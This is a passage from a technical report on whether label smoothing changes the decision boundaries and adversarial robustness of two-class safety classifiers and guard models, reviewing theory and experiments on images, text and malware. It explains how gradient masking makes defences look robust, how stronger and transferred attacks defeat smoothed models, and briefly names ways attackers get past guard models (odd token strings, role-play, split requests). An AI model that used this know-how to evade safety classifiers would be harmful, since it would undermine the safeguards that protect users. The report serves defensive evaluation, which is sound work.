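This is Fisher's linear discriminant (1936). If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to the feature's mean divided by its variance, so noisier features get smaller weights. The smoothing level ε affects the length of w but not its direction, so under these assumptions, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 would shrink the scores without moving the boundary.

The same argument works for hard labels because their loss is also convex. With unlimited Gaussian data the two classes overlap, so the hard-label loss has its minimum at finite weights. For classes of equal size, plain logistic regression gives w = 2Σ⁻¹μ, which is again Fisher's direction. Smoothing can therefore change the boundary in this model only when data are limited and hard-label training fits noise in the sample.

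With limited data, Beck and colleagues obtain Fisher's direction exactly only if the loss is quadratic, growing with the square of the distance from the target. The result holds for any distribution of features, provided there are more examples than features. The label smoothing loss is close to quadratic only near its minimum. At ε = 0.05, logits of 0 and 5.89 are equally far from the target of 2.94, but the loss is 0.49 above its minimum at 0 and only 0.10 above it at 5.89. Examples near the boundary therefore keep some of their extra influence, and the resulting direction may differ from Fisher's.

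The numerical experiments do not settle how much this matters, because they use a squared-logit penalty in place of label smoothing:

L = (1 − α) ln(1 + e^(−z)) + αz²

Many of the simulations set α to 0.2 or 0.4, which puts the target logit at about 0.68 or 0.32. Label smoothing would need ε of about 0.34 or 0.42 to produce the same targets, far above the usual 0.05.

Beck and colleagues find that the strength of the penalty has little effect on the direction when data are nearly Gaussian. In a simulation with 1,000 features, 1,500 examples and noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, the direction changed abruptly as soon as they introduced the penalty, then stayed fairly stable as they varied its strength. It was less stable when the tails were heavier. The result could plausibly extend to ε = 0.05 on the features of a real safety classifier, but this is untested.

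### When the new direction improves accuracy

To compare accuracy, Beck and colleagues use a model in which a single direction carries all the information about the class. Unsafe examples average +1 along this direction and safe ones average −1. The noise has a standard deviation of σ_f along this direction and σ_n along each of the others.

The difference is clearest when the signal has no noise (σ_f = 0). The signal is then exactly +1 for every unsafe example and −1 for every safe one, so a classifier that uses only the signal makes no errors. In the high-dimensional limit, training with hard labels produces this classifier when d/N is below 1/2. Above 1/2, some combination of the irrelevant features also separates the training examples by chance. Adding it to the signal widens the margin on the training set, so the maximum-margin classifier includes it and makes errors on new inputs.

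Smoothing removes this incentive. If w uses only the signal, every logit can equal its target exactly, and no other weights can give a lower loss. With more examples than features, this solution is unique, so generalization is perfect up to d/N = 1. For a classifier with 1,000 features, the number of training examples needed falls from about 2,000 to about 1,000. The proof requires only a convex loss with a finite minimum, so it applies to label smoothing as well as the squared penalty.

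Training may take a long time to reach that solution. In a simulation with d/N = 0.7, a weakly penalized classifier first overfitted like the hard-label one and began to generalize only much later, a delay known as grokking. The delay grew without limit as the penalty approached zero. A developer who uses weak smoothing and stops training early could therefore end up with nearly the same boundary as with hard labels.

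If the signal is noisy, smoothing can help or hurt. Beck and colleagues prove that, when there are more examples than features, the penalized classifier's accuracy does not depend on σ_n, the scale of the irrelevant noise. If that noise doubles, the optimal weights on it halve, and every logit stays the same. The hard-label classifier's accuracy does depend on σ_n. At d/N = 0.7 it falls towards 50% as σ_n grows, because the maximum-margin classifier relies more and more on irrelevant features. Smoothing therefore improves accuracy when σ_n is above some threshold and reduces it when σ_n is below.

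Label smoothing can do worse than hard labels because clustering the logits can also overfit. The classifier can use the irrelevant features to cancel noise in the signal, which makes the training logits cluster more tightly than the logits of new inputs. At d/N = 0.4, where random labels are usually not separable, the accuracy of the hard-label classifier levels off above chance as σ_n grows, and the conditions that favour smoothing change. Developers have no single rule for determining whether smoothing will help on a given dataset.

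Weight decay also keeps the weights finite, but it does not have the same effects. With a weight-decay strength of 0.2, the simulated classifier did not reach perfect accuracy throughout d/N = 1/2 to 1 when the signal was noiseless, and its accuracy still depended on σ_n. Weight decay penalizes weight size directly, so it resists the rescaling that keeps the logits constant.

Beck and colleagues also tested their predictions on image features. They froze a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to its 512 features, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 9,000 for testing. Accuracy rose sharply when they added the squared-logit penalty and levelled off as they strengthened it. They then stretched the part of the features that does not separate the class means. The classifier without the penalty lost substantial accuracy, more than the penalized one did.

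"Robust" has a narrow meaning here, because a new classifier was trained on each stretched dataset. The theorem also compares classifiers that have each adapted to their own noise level. Neither result covers a fixed classifier that receives noisier inputs after deployment. For example, suppose σ_f = 0.5, σ_n = 1, and the weights outside the signal have half the length of the signal weight. The accuracy is then 92%. If σ_n triples after deployment, accuracy drops to 74%, and only retraining would restore it.

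### Accuracy and worst-case distance

An example with two features shows that the most accurate boundary can be closer to the data than a less accurate one. Unsafe inputs have mean (1, 1), safe inputs have mean (−1, −1), and there are equal numbers of each. In both classes the features are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 1 and 4. Fisher's direction is (1/1, 1/4) = (1, 0.25). The alternative direction, (1, 1), points from the safe mean to the unsafe mean.

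Accuracy is Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For Fisher's direction the fraction is 1.25/√1.25 = 1.12, which gives an accuracy of 86.8%. For (1, 1) it is 2/√5 = 0.89, which gives 81.4%. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is w·μ/‖w‖, which is 1.21 for Fisher's direction and 1.41 for (1, 1). The last two columns of the table give the accuracy after an attacker moves every input by up to 0.5 or 1 in the most harmful direction.

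| Direction of w | Accuracy | Distance from class mean | Accuracy, edits up to 0.5 | Accuracy, edits up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | 86.8% | 1.21 | 74.4% | 57.8% |
| (1, 1) | 81.4% | 1.41 | 71.8% | 60.3% |

Fisher's direction works better under natural variation because it gives less weight to the noisy second feature. It also works better under small edits, since more inputs start on the correct side. Once edits exceed about 0.77, (1, 1) does better because its longer distance to the boundary matters more. Hard labels with unlimited data would also lead to Fisher's direction here, so the trade-off between the two boundaries need not come from smoothing.

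The best direction also depends on how an attacker can change the features. If each feature can move by at most a fixed amount, Fisher's direction is best in this example at every edit size below 1, but the example is a special case because its two means are equal in size. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) prove in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* that under such edits the most accurate and the most robust classifiers coincide only when the means satisfy a strict symmetry condition, which they consider unrealistic. The ordinary accuracy lost by choosing the robust classifier grows at most with the square of the edit size, so it is small for small edits.

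*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) finds that the trade-off grows when the classes are imbalanced. This could be relevant to guard models, which may receive far more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

The two measures can diverge much further when some features vary little. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) shows that a boundary can tilt along a low-variance direction while changing almost no classifications. In the paper's example, the variances are 1 and one millionth, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of classifications. If the class means differ only along the high-variance direction, that tilt cuts the distance from each mean to the boundary to about a sixth.

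Logit clustering can produce this kind of tilt because the optimal weights on irrelevant features grow as their noise shrinks. In the earlier example with 92% accuracy, the distance from a class mean to the boundary is 0.89 when σ_n = 1. If σ_n were 0.1 during both training and use, the weights on the irrelevant features would be ten times as large, and the distance would fall to 0.20 with accuracy still at 92%. An attacker who can change those low-noise features could then fool the classifier much more easily. In practice, training might stop before the weights grew that large, since convergence slowed in the simulations when σ_n was very small.

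Strong weight decay pushes the boundary the other way. Tanay and Griffin found that heavily regularized support vector machines approach the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. In the two-feature example, this classifier corresponds to (1, 1). By their measure, it has the weakest adversarial examples. Label smoothing and weight decay both reduce overconfidence, but they can produce boundaries with different strengths.

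### Linear probes and fine-tuned encoders

The theory applies most directly to linear probes on frozen activations, such as those of Cunningham and colleagues, because training cannot change the features. For a probe with 4,000 features and 6,000 training prompts, the ratio of features to prompts (d/N) is 0.67, and smoothing could change the probe's direction considerably. With 100,000 prompts, the ratio is 0.04, and hard and smoothed labels should give nearly the same boundary if the activations are roughly Gaussian and the classes overlap.

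Real activations may not meet these conditions. Harmless prompts could vary more than harmful ones, which would give the two classes different covariances. Hard and smoothed labels might then lead to different boundaries even with unlimited data. Beck and colleagues also set the constant b to zero in their two-class analysis, so their proof does not cover what happens to the offset when only 1% of prompts are unsafe. Finally, an attacker edits words, and a small change in wording can move the activations a long way, so distance in activation space may not reflect how much an attacker has to change.

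Developers can check whether smoothing changes the boundary's direction by training the same probe with and without it and computing the cosine between the two weight vectors. If the cosine is close to 1 and b/‖w‖ is nearly unchanged, the boundary at 0.5 has barely moved, even if the scores look very different. If the cosine is lower, they can compare |z|/‖w‖, the distance to the boundary, on held-out prompts to see whether the new boundary is closer to them or farther away.

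The proof does not cover a fully fine-tuned encoder, because its features change during training. Training can then tighten the logit clusters by reshaping the features, as in neural collapse, instead of rotating the final weights. The distance formula also stops being a reliable measure of how easy a prompt is to attack. If the encoder halves every feature and the last layer doubles its weights, every distance in feature space halves, but the logits stay the same and no prompt becomes easier to attack.

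For small changes to the encoder's numerical input, the distance to the boundary is roughly |z| divided by the length of the logit's gradient with respect to that input. Smoothing may reduce both |z| and the gradient's length, and the linear theory does not determine which falls faster. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* extends its maximum-margin result to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer under further conditions. Beck and colleagues name joint training of the features and the classifier as a main open problem for logit clustering.

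## Experiments on adversarial inputs

The linear theory does not settle whether label smoothing makes a deep network harder to attack, so researchers have attacked networks trained with and without it. Image studies in 2019 reported large gains in robustness, but by 2020 most of those gains had disappeared under stronger attacks. Later experiments on text and malware, some on two-class tasks, reported smaller gains.

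### How gradient attacks work

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute how its loss changes with each pixel of an image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this information step by step. The attacker sets a limit δ on the change to any pixel, starts at a random point within the limit and repeats the update

x ← P(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, η is the step size, and P moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes similar steps but starts from the original image. Adversarial training uses a search like this to alter the training images. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

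### Early gains on images

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and the photographs of CIFAR-10. Their α is the total target probability given to the wrong classes, so it would equal ε with two classes. The table gives accuracy under attack for a small convolutional network on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Without an attack, every version was at least 98% accurate.

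| Attack | Hard labels | α = 0.005 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, δ = 0.2 | 11.4% | 81.7% | 70.0% | 39.8% | 94.0% |
| BIM, δ = 0.4 | 0.0% | 81.5% | 68.9% | 16.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 3.5% | 18.3% | 38.0% | 57.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.6% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 44.2% |

Under BIM, label smoothing that moved just 0.5% of the target mass raised accuracy from 11.4% to 81.7%. But doubling the perturbation limit δ lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 44 points for the adversarially trained network. A higher limit gives the attacker every option it had before and many new ones, so an accuracy that hardly falls suggests that the attack's search got stuck.

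The benefit also depended on the attack. Of the three smoothing levels, α = 0.005 gave the best result under BIM and the worst under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The latter two attacks have no adjustable limit on the size of the edit, so the lower accuracies under them do not by themselves prove that BIM missed successful edits. On SVHN, smoothing at α = 0.1 raised accuracy under BIM at δ = 0.05 from 11.7% to 42.1%, about the same as adversarial training, but under Carlini–Wagner only from 3.1% to 4.4%. Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledge in a footnote that they ran too few Carlini–Wagner iterations on this network and that more would have broken it.

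They explain the gains with an argument from Shafahi and colleagues, whose 2019 paper asked in its title whether label smoothing and logit squeezing could replace adversarial training. If the logit is roughly linear near an input, an attacker can reverse a two-class verdict when

δ ≥ |z| / ‖∇z‖₁

where ‖∇z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the logit's gradient. Smoothing makes the gradient smaller, which raises the right-hand side. But Goibert and Dohmatob's version of the formula has 1 in place of |z|, so it leaves out that smoothing makes |z| smaller too.

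The paper's only two-class experiment is a simulation with linear classifiers and Gaussian features. It tests adversarial label smoothing, a variant that moves some of the target probability to the class the classifier scores lowest. With two classes, this softens an example's target only while the classifier labels the example correctly. Under attack, the variant did better than the classifier that is most accurate on unattacked inputs, especially at low α.

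In theory, this advantage should disappear with enough data and training. If z is the logit in the correct direction, the variant's loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)) + α·max(z, 0), which is convex. By the argument of Beck and colleagues, every convex loss has the same best direction when Gaussian data are unlimited, and here that is the direction of the most accurate classifier. The simulated gain therefore probably came from a limited sample or unfinished training.

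### What stronger attacks found

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the finding that label smoothing improves robustness to attack, using a large image network, WideResNet-34-10, trained on CIFAR-10. With hard labels, the network's accuracy was 95.4% without an attack and 0% under PGD with a perturbation limit of δ = 8/255. Smoothing raised accuracy under the same attack to about 75%. To test this robustness further, the paper compared the smoothed network with an adversarially trained one under a wider range of attacks with the same perturbation limit.

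| Attack | Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps of adaptive size | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Output Diversified Initialization, 20 restarts | 0.2% | 49.1% |

An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because images that survive it may fail under a better one. One attack succeeded on nearly every image, so the smoothed network's true accuracy within this perturbation limit is at most 0.2%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was about two percentage points lower under the strongest attack than under ordinary PGD.

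Transferred attacks, which don't use the smoothed network's gradients, support the same conclusion. Fu and colleagues used PGD to create altered images against an ordinary hard-label network, then tested the other networks on them. Accuracy was 8.2% for the smoothed network and 85.2% for the adversarially trained one. Altered images that fool the smoothed network therefore exist close to the originals, but PGD usually fails to find them when it follows that network's own gradients.

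The smoothing was far stronger than safety developers normally use. For two classes, α = 0.9 corresponds to ε = 0.45 and targets of 0.55 and 0.45. Fu and colleagues chose α = 0.9 because accuracy under PGD peaked there, and they saw a marked effect only when α exceeded 0.3 (ε = 0.15). At the usual ε of 0.05, a safety classifier might not show even the apparent gain.

Fu and colleagues still consider smoothing worth trying where a low level of defence is needed quickly and with little computation. The transfer result weakens that case, because an attacker can get past smoothing with only an ordinary network and a standard attack.

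### How a weak test overstates robustness

An attack can fail because no successful edit exists or because it searched the wrong region. Suppose an attacker can change one feature of an unsafe input by up to 1 in either direction, and the logit starts at 2.9. When the feature decreases, the logit falls to 2.4 at −0.3 and then rises again. When the feature increases, the logit rises to 3.0 at +0.1 and then drops to −0.5 at +0.8, which flips the verdict to safe. An attack that follows the gradient in small steps from the original input decreases the feature and stops at 2.4, so the test counts the verdict as robust. If the attack starts at +0.5 instead, it increases the feature and finds the error.

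This problem is called gradient masking. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, smoothing at α = 0.9 narrowed the range of the logits from roughly [−5, 15] to roughly [−0.08, 0.7]. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a uniformly smaller gradient would not change its steps. The problem must therefore come from the gradient's direction, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find out why smoothing changes it. Larger steps and different starting points helped their attacks get around the masking.

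Attacking a two-class classifier with its smoothed training loss can also make it look more robust than it is. At ε = 0.05, the target logit for an unsafe input is 2.94. If the input's logit is already 3.5, the attack increases the loss by raising the logit further, which makes the input look more unsafe. Developers can avoid this problem by having the attack lower the logit directly. The problem does not explain the result on CIFAR-10, where PGD left the smoothed network with 74.8% accuracy when it used hard-label cross-entropy and 74.1% when it used the gap between logits.

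A sound evaluation runs several different attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) combined two versions of Auto-PGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts, with a MultiTargeted attack of 200 steps and ten restarts. The full AutoAttack suite adds Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Transferred attacks are another check that does not depend on the defended model's gradients.

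Some warning signs can be spotted without running a new attack. The smoothed network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.0% to 74.8% when PGD took twice as many steps of half the size, even though finer steps normally make a search at least as effective. Other signs are accuracy that hardly falls as the perturbation limit grows, as in the MNIST results, and a transferred attack that works better than a direct one.

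Gradient masking also occurs in adversarially trained networks. Gowal and colleagues found that one network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, was 71.1% accurate under 20-step PGD and 60.6% accurate under their stronger suite of attacks. They also note that adversarial training with fewer than seven search steps often causes gradient masking. Goibert and Dohmatob used three steps to save time, so they compared smoothing with a weak form of adversarial training.

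### Smoothing within adversarial training

Label smoothing brought no improvement in any setting when Gowal and colleagues applied it to networks that already trained on altered inputs. They used CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra images, which raised accuracy under attack from 50.8% to 58.4%. Another classifier had labeled the extra images, so some of the labels were wrong. The researchers expected label smoothing to counteract these errors and tried it separately on the original and the extra images.

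Softer labels have helped when they differ from one image to the next. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reviews methods that take soft targets from a second network or from the model's own earlier predictions. These methods improve adversarial training and reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on new images as training continues. The paper notes that researchers still lack a unified explanation of why these methods work. Unlike uniform smoothing, such targets also carry information about each image, for example that a particular cat looks like a dog.

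Recent work also varies the amount of smoothing by example or by class. Hard examples can make adversarial training less effective, and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds ordinary label smoothing inadequate for them. It proposes smoothing each example in proportion to its difficulty. By contrast, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) smooths hard classes less than easy ones. It compares a uniform target mass of 0.2 on the wrong classes with 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Average accuracy under attack was similar, but accuracy on the worst class was significantly higher with unequal smoothing.

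The class-based recipe would also shift a safety classifier's decision boundary. If unsafe content were the harder class, the targets would be 0.95 for unsafe and 0.35 for safe. By the formula for unequal smoothing, the ideal boundary at a threshold of 0.5 would then move to a true risk of 25%, and the classifier would catch more attacks partly because it flagged more inputs overall. A threshold of 0.65 would restore the original boundary, so a fair test would need to use that threshold or compare classifiers at the same false alarm rate.

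### Word substitutions in text

*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence for text-based safety classifiers. The experiments used fine-tuned versions of BERT, a pretrained language model, and two smaller relatives, distilBERT and ALBERT. In the three two-class tasks, the models classified film reviews (SST-2 and MR) and restaurant reviews (Yelp) as positive or negative. Most results use a mixing weight of α = 0.45, so ε = 0.225 and the targets are 0.775 and 0.225.

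All the attacks replace words. TextFooler ranks the words in a text by their importance to the classifier's prediction and replaces the important ones with synonyms. BAE takes replacements from a language model that predicts missing words. Both query the classifier repeatedly and need no access to its weights. SemAttack and a method that Yang and colleagues call the gradient-based attack use the weights to compute gradients, which guide the search for replacements.

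The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that an attack causes the model to misclassify. In the table, accuracy after the attack is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. All results are for BERT, whose clean accuracy changed by less than one point on each task.

| Task and attack | Success, hard labels | Success, ε = 0.225 | Accuracy after attack, hard labels | Accuracy after attack, ε = 0.225 |
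|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 96.4% | 88.9% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| SST-2, BAE | 57.1% | 53.4% | 39.4% | 42.9% |
| SST-2, SemAttack | 86.4% | 54.1% | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| SST-2, gradient-based | 98.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 15.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 99.3% | 92.9% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| Yelp, BAE | 55.4% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 53.6% |
| Yelp, SemAttack | 93.6% | 36.2% | 6.3% | 62.4% |
| Yelp, gradient-based | 99.9% | 87.0% | 0.1% | 12.4% |
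| MR, TextFooler | 92.5% | 92.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| MR, BAE | 62.1% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| MR, SemAttack | 83.2% | 76.3% | 14.2% | 19.8% |

Smoothing lowered every attack success rate in the table, but TextFooler still fooled the smoothed classifier on about nine in ten texts. The effect was less consistent for the other models. On MR, TextFooler's success rate against distilBERT rose from 94.9% to 95.9%, and on SST-2, BAE's success rate against ALBERT rose from 60.2% to 65.0%.

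At the more usual ε of 0.05, the gains were small. Yang and colleagues tested BERT and distilBERT on SST-2 and Yelp with TextFooler and BAE. Attack success rates fell in all eight comparisons, but by less than 2.5 points in seven of them. On SST-2, for example, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 96.4% to 94.4%. Some of these differences could be noise, since Yang and colleagues report only that the standard deviation over three runs was below 2 points.

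The gains were smallest on MR, which has only 8,530 training texts, compared with about 67,000 for SST-2 and about 560,000 for Yelp. If hard labels make boundaries brittle when training data is scarce, one would expect the largest gains on MR. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as text length, so three datasets cannot establish a trend.

The gains also shrank when the reviews came from another source. When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 and attacked it on Yelp, smoothing reduced TextFooler's success from 99.6% to 98.3% and SemAttack's from 95.8% to 68.2%. In tasks with more than two classes, smoothing reduced TextFooler's success by 11 points on four-class news topics and by less than half a point on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

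After successful gradient-based attacks on SST-2, the smoothed BERT had an average confidence of 76.4%, compared with 98.8% for the hard-label model. Yang and colleagues count this lower confidence as a further benefit of label smoothing, but it is close to the maximum ideal confidence of 77.5% at ε = 0.225. A reviewer who looks for low confidence would have to lower the cutoff for the smoothed model, and many of the errors would still look confident.

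### Do score-based attacks answer the objection?

TextFooler and BAE don't compute gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop them. Merely compressing the scores should not stop them either, because the same edit still lowers the score most. Their results are therefore better evidence of real robustness than those of SemAttack or the gradient-based attack.

Comparing TextFooler with SemAttack on Yelp also suggests gradient masking in SemAttack's results. TextFooler's success rate was 6 points higher than SemAttack's with hard labels and 57 points higher with smoothing. Smoothing hindered SemAttack much more, even though SemAttack uses the classifier's weights. The two attacks search different sets of replacements, so the comparison is not exact, but the pattern resembles the one Fu and colleagues found for images. The smoothed model's 6.9% accuracy under TextFooler is therefore a safer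 guide to its robustness than its 62.4% under SemAttack.

Score-based attacks can also miss edits that would work. TextFooler, for example, changes words one at a time and can miss a pair of replacements that works only in combination. If smoothing changes which single edits look promising, it could make this search less effective without removing the successful edits. Yang and colleagues could have checked this by testing the smoothed model on the altered reviews that fooled the hard-label model, but they report no such transfer test. They also do not compare smoothing with adversarial training.

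In some attacks counted as successful, the classifier may be right to change its prediction. In one of the paper's examples, BAE replaces "half-baked" with "warm" in a negative review, which arguably makes the review more positive. The success rate therefore partly depends on how well the replacements preserve meaning.

For a guard model, these results support at most a small gain in robustness to word substitutions at a threshold of 0.5. Yang and colleagues tested only word-level changes, but attackers can also add long strings of odd tokens, invent a role-play or split a request into parts. The tests also don't measure stability under ordinary paraphrasing, where nobody is searching for wording that makes the classifier fail.

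### Malware detection

*DeepTrust* tests a real two-class safety problem, but its label smoothing differs from the uniform kind. The target for an app is

(1 − λ)y + λf(x)

where y is 1 for malware and 0 for a harmless app, f(x) is the score from a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees), and λ is the weight on that score. At λ = 0.2, a malware app that the forest scores at 0.9 gets a target of 0.98, while one that it scores at 0.1 gets 0.82. Uniform smoothing with α = 0.2 would give both a target of 0.90. The method therefore softens labels most where the forest disagrees with them, and it passes on some of what the forest has learned.

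*DeepTrust* trained a small neural network on 75,000 Android apps, nine in ten of them harmless. It described each app by about 1.46 million yes/no features, such as the permissions the app requests. The attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features and see the detector's score after every query. The table gives the share of 1,250 malware apps that each network detected and the share of 5,000 harmless apps that it wrongly flagged.

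| Training | False alarms | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Smoothed, λ = 0.2 | 0.46% | 77.4% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Smoothed, λ = 0.4 | 0.78% | 79.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Adversarial training, up to 75 changes | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training, up to 100 changes | 1.56% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 17.6% | 9.6% |

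At λ = 0.2, smoothing raised detection under 25 changes by 5.3 points, or 66 apps, while adversarial training raised it by 16 to 22 points. Under 100 changes, the gain from smoothing was only seven apps. *DeepTrust* reports that weights of 0.1 and 0.2 improved detection under attack and that high weights reduced it. A likely reason is that high weights make the network imitate the forest too closely, and the forest is itself weak under attack. In a separate comparison, a random forest detected only 5.3% of malware under 25 changes. When λ exceeds 0.5, a malware app that the forest classifies as harmless can also get a target below 0.5.

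The false-alarm rates complicate the comparison, because a detector that flags more apps usually catches more malware. Adversarial training with up to 100 changes produced about four times as many false alarms as hard labels, and smoothing at λ = 0.4 produced about twice as many. *DeepTrust* relaxed its 1% limit on false alarms for this experiment. Setting every network's threshold to the same false-alarm rate would probably narrow the gaps.

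Adversarial training also changed the network's outputs more than label smoothing did. Across the validation apps, the correlation with the hard-label network's logits was 0.97 for smoothing at λ = 0.2 and between 0.82 and 0.87 for the two adversarially trained networks. The higher correlation is consistent with smoothing's smaller gain, though smoothing could still have made a useful change near the boundary.

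*DeepTrust* did not test uniform smoothing, so the benefit at λ = 0.2 could come from softer targets, from the forest's information about individual apps or from both. A developer could separate these explanations by giving each app the average target for its class, malware or harmless, then repeating the attacks.

The full *DeepTrust* system won a 2025 competition on robust malware detection. It passes each app through a sequence of networks, one of which combines adversarial training with smoothing at λ = 0.5. With a false-alarm rate just below 1%, the system detected 43.3% of malware when attackers could make 25 changes and 19.9% when they could make 100. There is no matching version without smoothing, so smoothing's contribution is unknown. The design is also meant to hinder an attacker's step-by-step search by making it unclear which network produced the score. The image experiments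 showed that a defence can make such a search fail even though successful edits remain possible. Testing the system on attacks transferred from a separately trained detector would help show whether that happened here.

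## Experiments with wrong, disputed and graded labels

Label smoothing has helped image networks learn when some of the training labels are wrong. The gains were much smaller in a test with two classes, and at high label error rates the opposite of smoothing worked better.

### Why safety labels are often wrong or disputed

Whether a prompt is unsafe is partly a matter of judgement, so careful annotators can disagree about a violent joke or a question about drug doses. Labelling policies also differ between datasets. Annotators for a children's app might label a frank question about sex "unsafe", while annotators for a medical chatbot label it "safe". A developer who merges the two datasets trains on contradictory labels. Models also supply many labels, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* notes that both people and models introduce errors into the data for guard models.

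The 27.5% disagreement rate in *Paved with True Intents* gives a rough idea of how often labels are wrong. If the second label was always right, the first was wrong 27.5% of the time. If both rounds of annotation made independent errors at the same rate e, they would disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so e would be about 16%. Both figures are well above the 5% error rate that a smoothing level of 0.05 implies.

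Most experiments corrupt labels at random, but real labeling errors often follow a pattern. If a labeling policy marks every question about drug doses as unsafe, the classifier learns that rule. Smoothing only lowers the target for those questions from 1 to 0.95, so the classifier still classifies them as unsafe.

### Smoothing compared with loss correction

In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They corrupted 20% of the training labels at random and left the test labels correct. They compared label smoothing with two kinds of loss correction, which adjust the loss for an assumed rate of label errors.

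Backward correction, the method of Natarajan and colleagues, uses targets outside the range 0 to 1. Forward correction changes the prediction instead. For two classes and an assumed error rate ρ, it replaces the score s with (1 − 2ρ)s + ρ, the probability that the possibly wrong label is "unsafe", and compares this value with the hard label. This limits the influence of badly mislabelled examples, as does Yamasaki and Tanaka's modified loss, which transforms the score in the same way.

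The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, with the strength of each method set to α = 0.1.

| Dataset and network | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

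Smoothing raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, making it competitive with loss correction at this strength, but loss correction generally gave the best accuracy at higher strengths. On ImageNet with 20% wrong labels, hard labels gave 70.9% accuracy, the best smoothing level 71.6% and the best forward correction 73.4%.

Smoothing also reduced memorisation of wrong labels. Lukasik and colleagues checked what a ResNet-32 predicted for the mislabelled images in its CIFAR-100 training set. With hard labels, it repeated the wrong label for 17.9% of them and gave the true class for 39.9%. With smoothing at α = 0.2, those figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. However, calibration worsened, with expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set rising from 0.111 to 0.156.

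A safety classifier might benefit less because it has only two classes. If 20% of labels are wrong in a ten-class problem and the errors are spread evenly, each wrong class gets about 2% of the labels, so the correct class still stands out clearly. With two classes, all the errors go to the same wrong class, and the split is 80 to 20.

### How smoothing can counter one-sided errors

Smoothing is equivalent to adding more random label errors, so its success is puzzling. Lukasik and colleagues explain this success as regularization that shrinks the weights, much as weight decay does.

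Wrong labels can move the decision boundary. In an experiment with a linear classifier and two well-separated groups of points, relabelling 5% of the negative group as positive moved the boundary towards the negative group. Label smoothing gradually moved it back, and so did weight decay.

Labeling errors in only one class can shift the decision boundary toward that class. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 5% of safe prompts as unsafe but label every unsafe prompt correctly, and treat each group as a single point. With hard labels, the errors keep the safe group's best logit at −2.94, while the unsafe group's logit can grow without limit. If it reaches 14, the boundary lies only 17% of the way from the safe group to the unsafe one, and the classifier flags many harmless prompts that fall between them.

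At ε = 0.05, the average target for the safe group is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which corresponds to a logit of −2.25. The unsafe group's logit stops at 2.94. This moves the boundary to 43% of the way from the safe group to the unsafe group, close to the midpoint. Smoothing helps here because it caps the logit of the correctly labelled group, which would otherwise keep growing and shift the boundary toward the other group.

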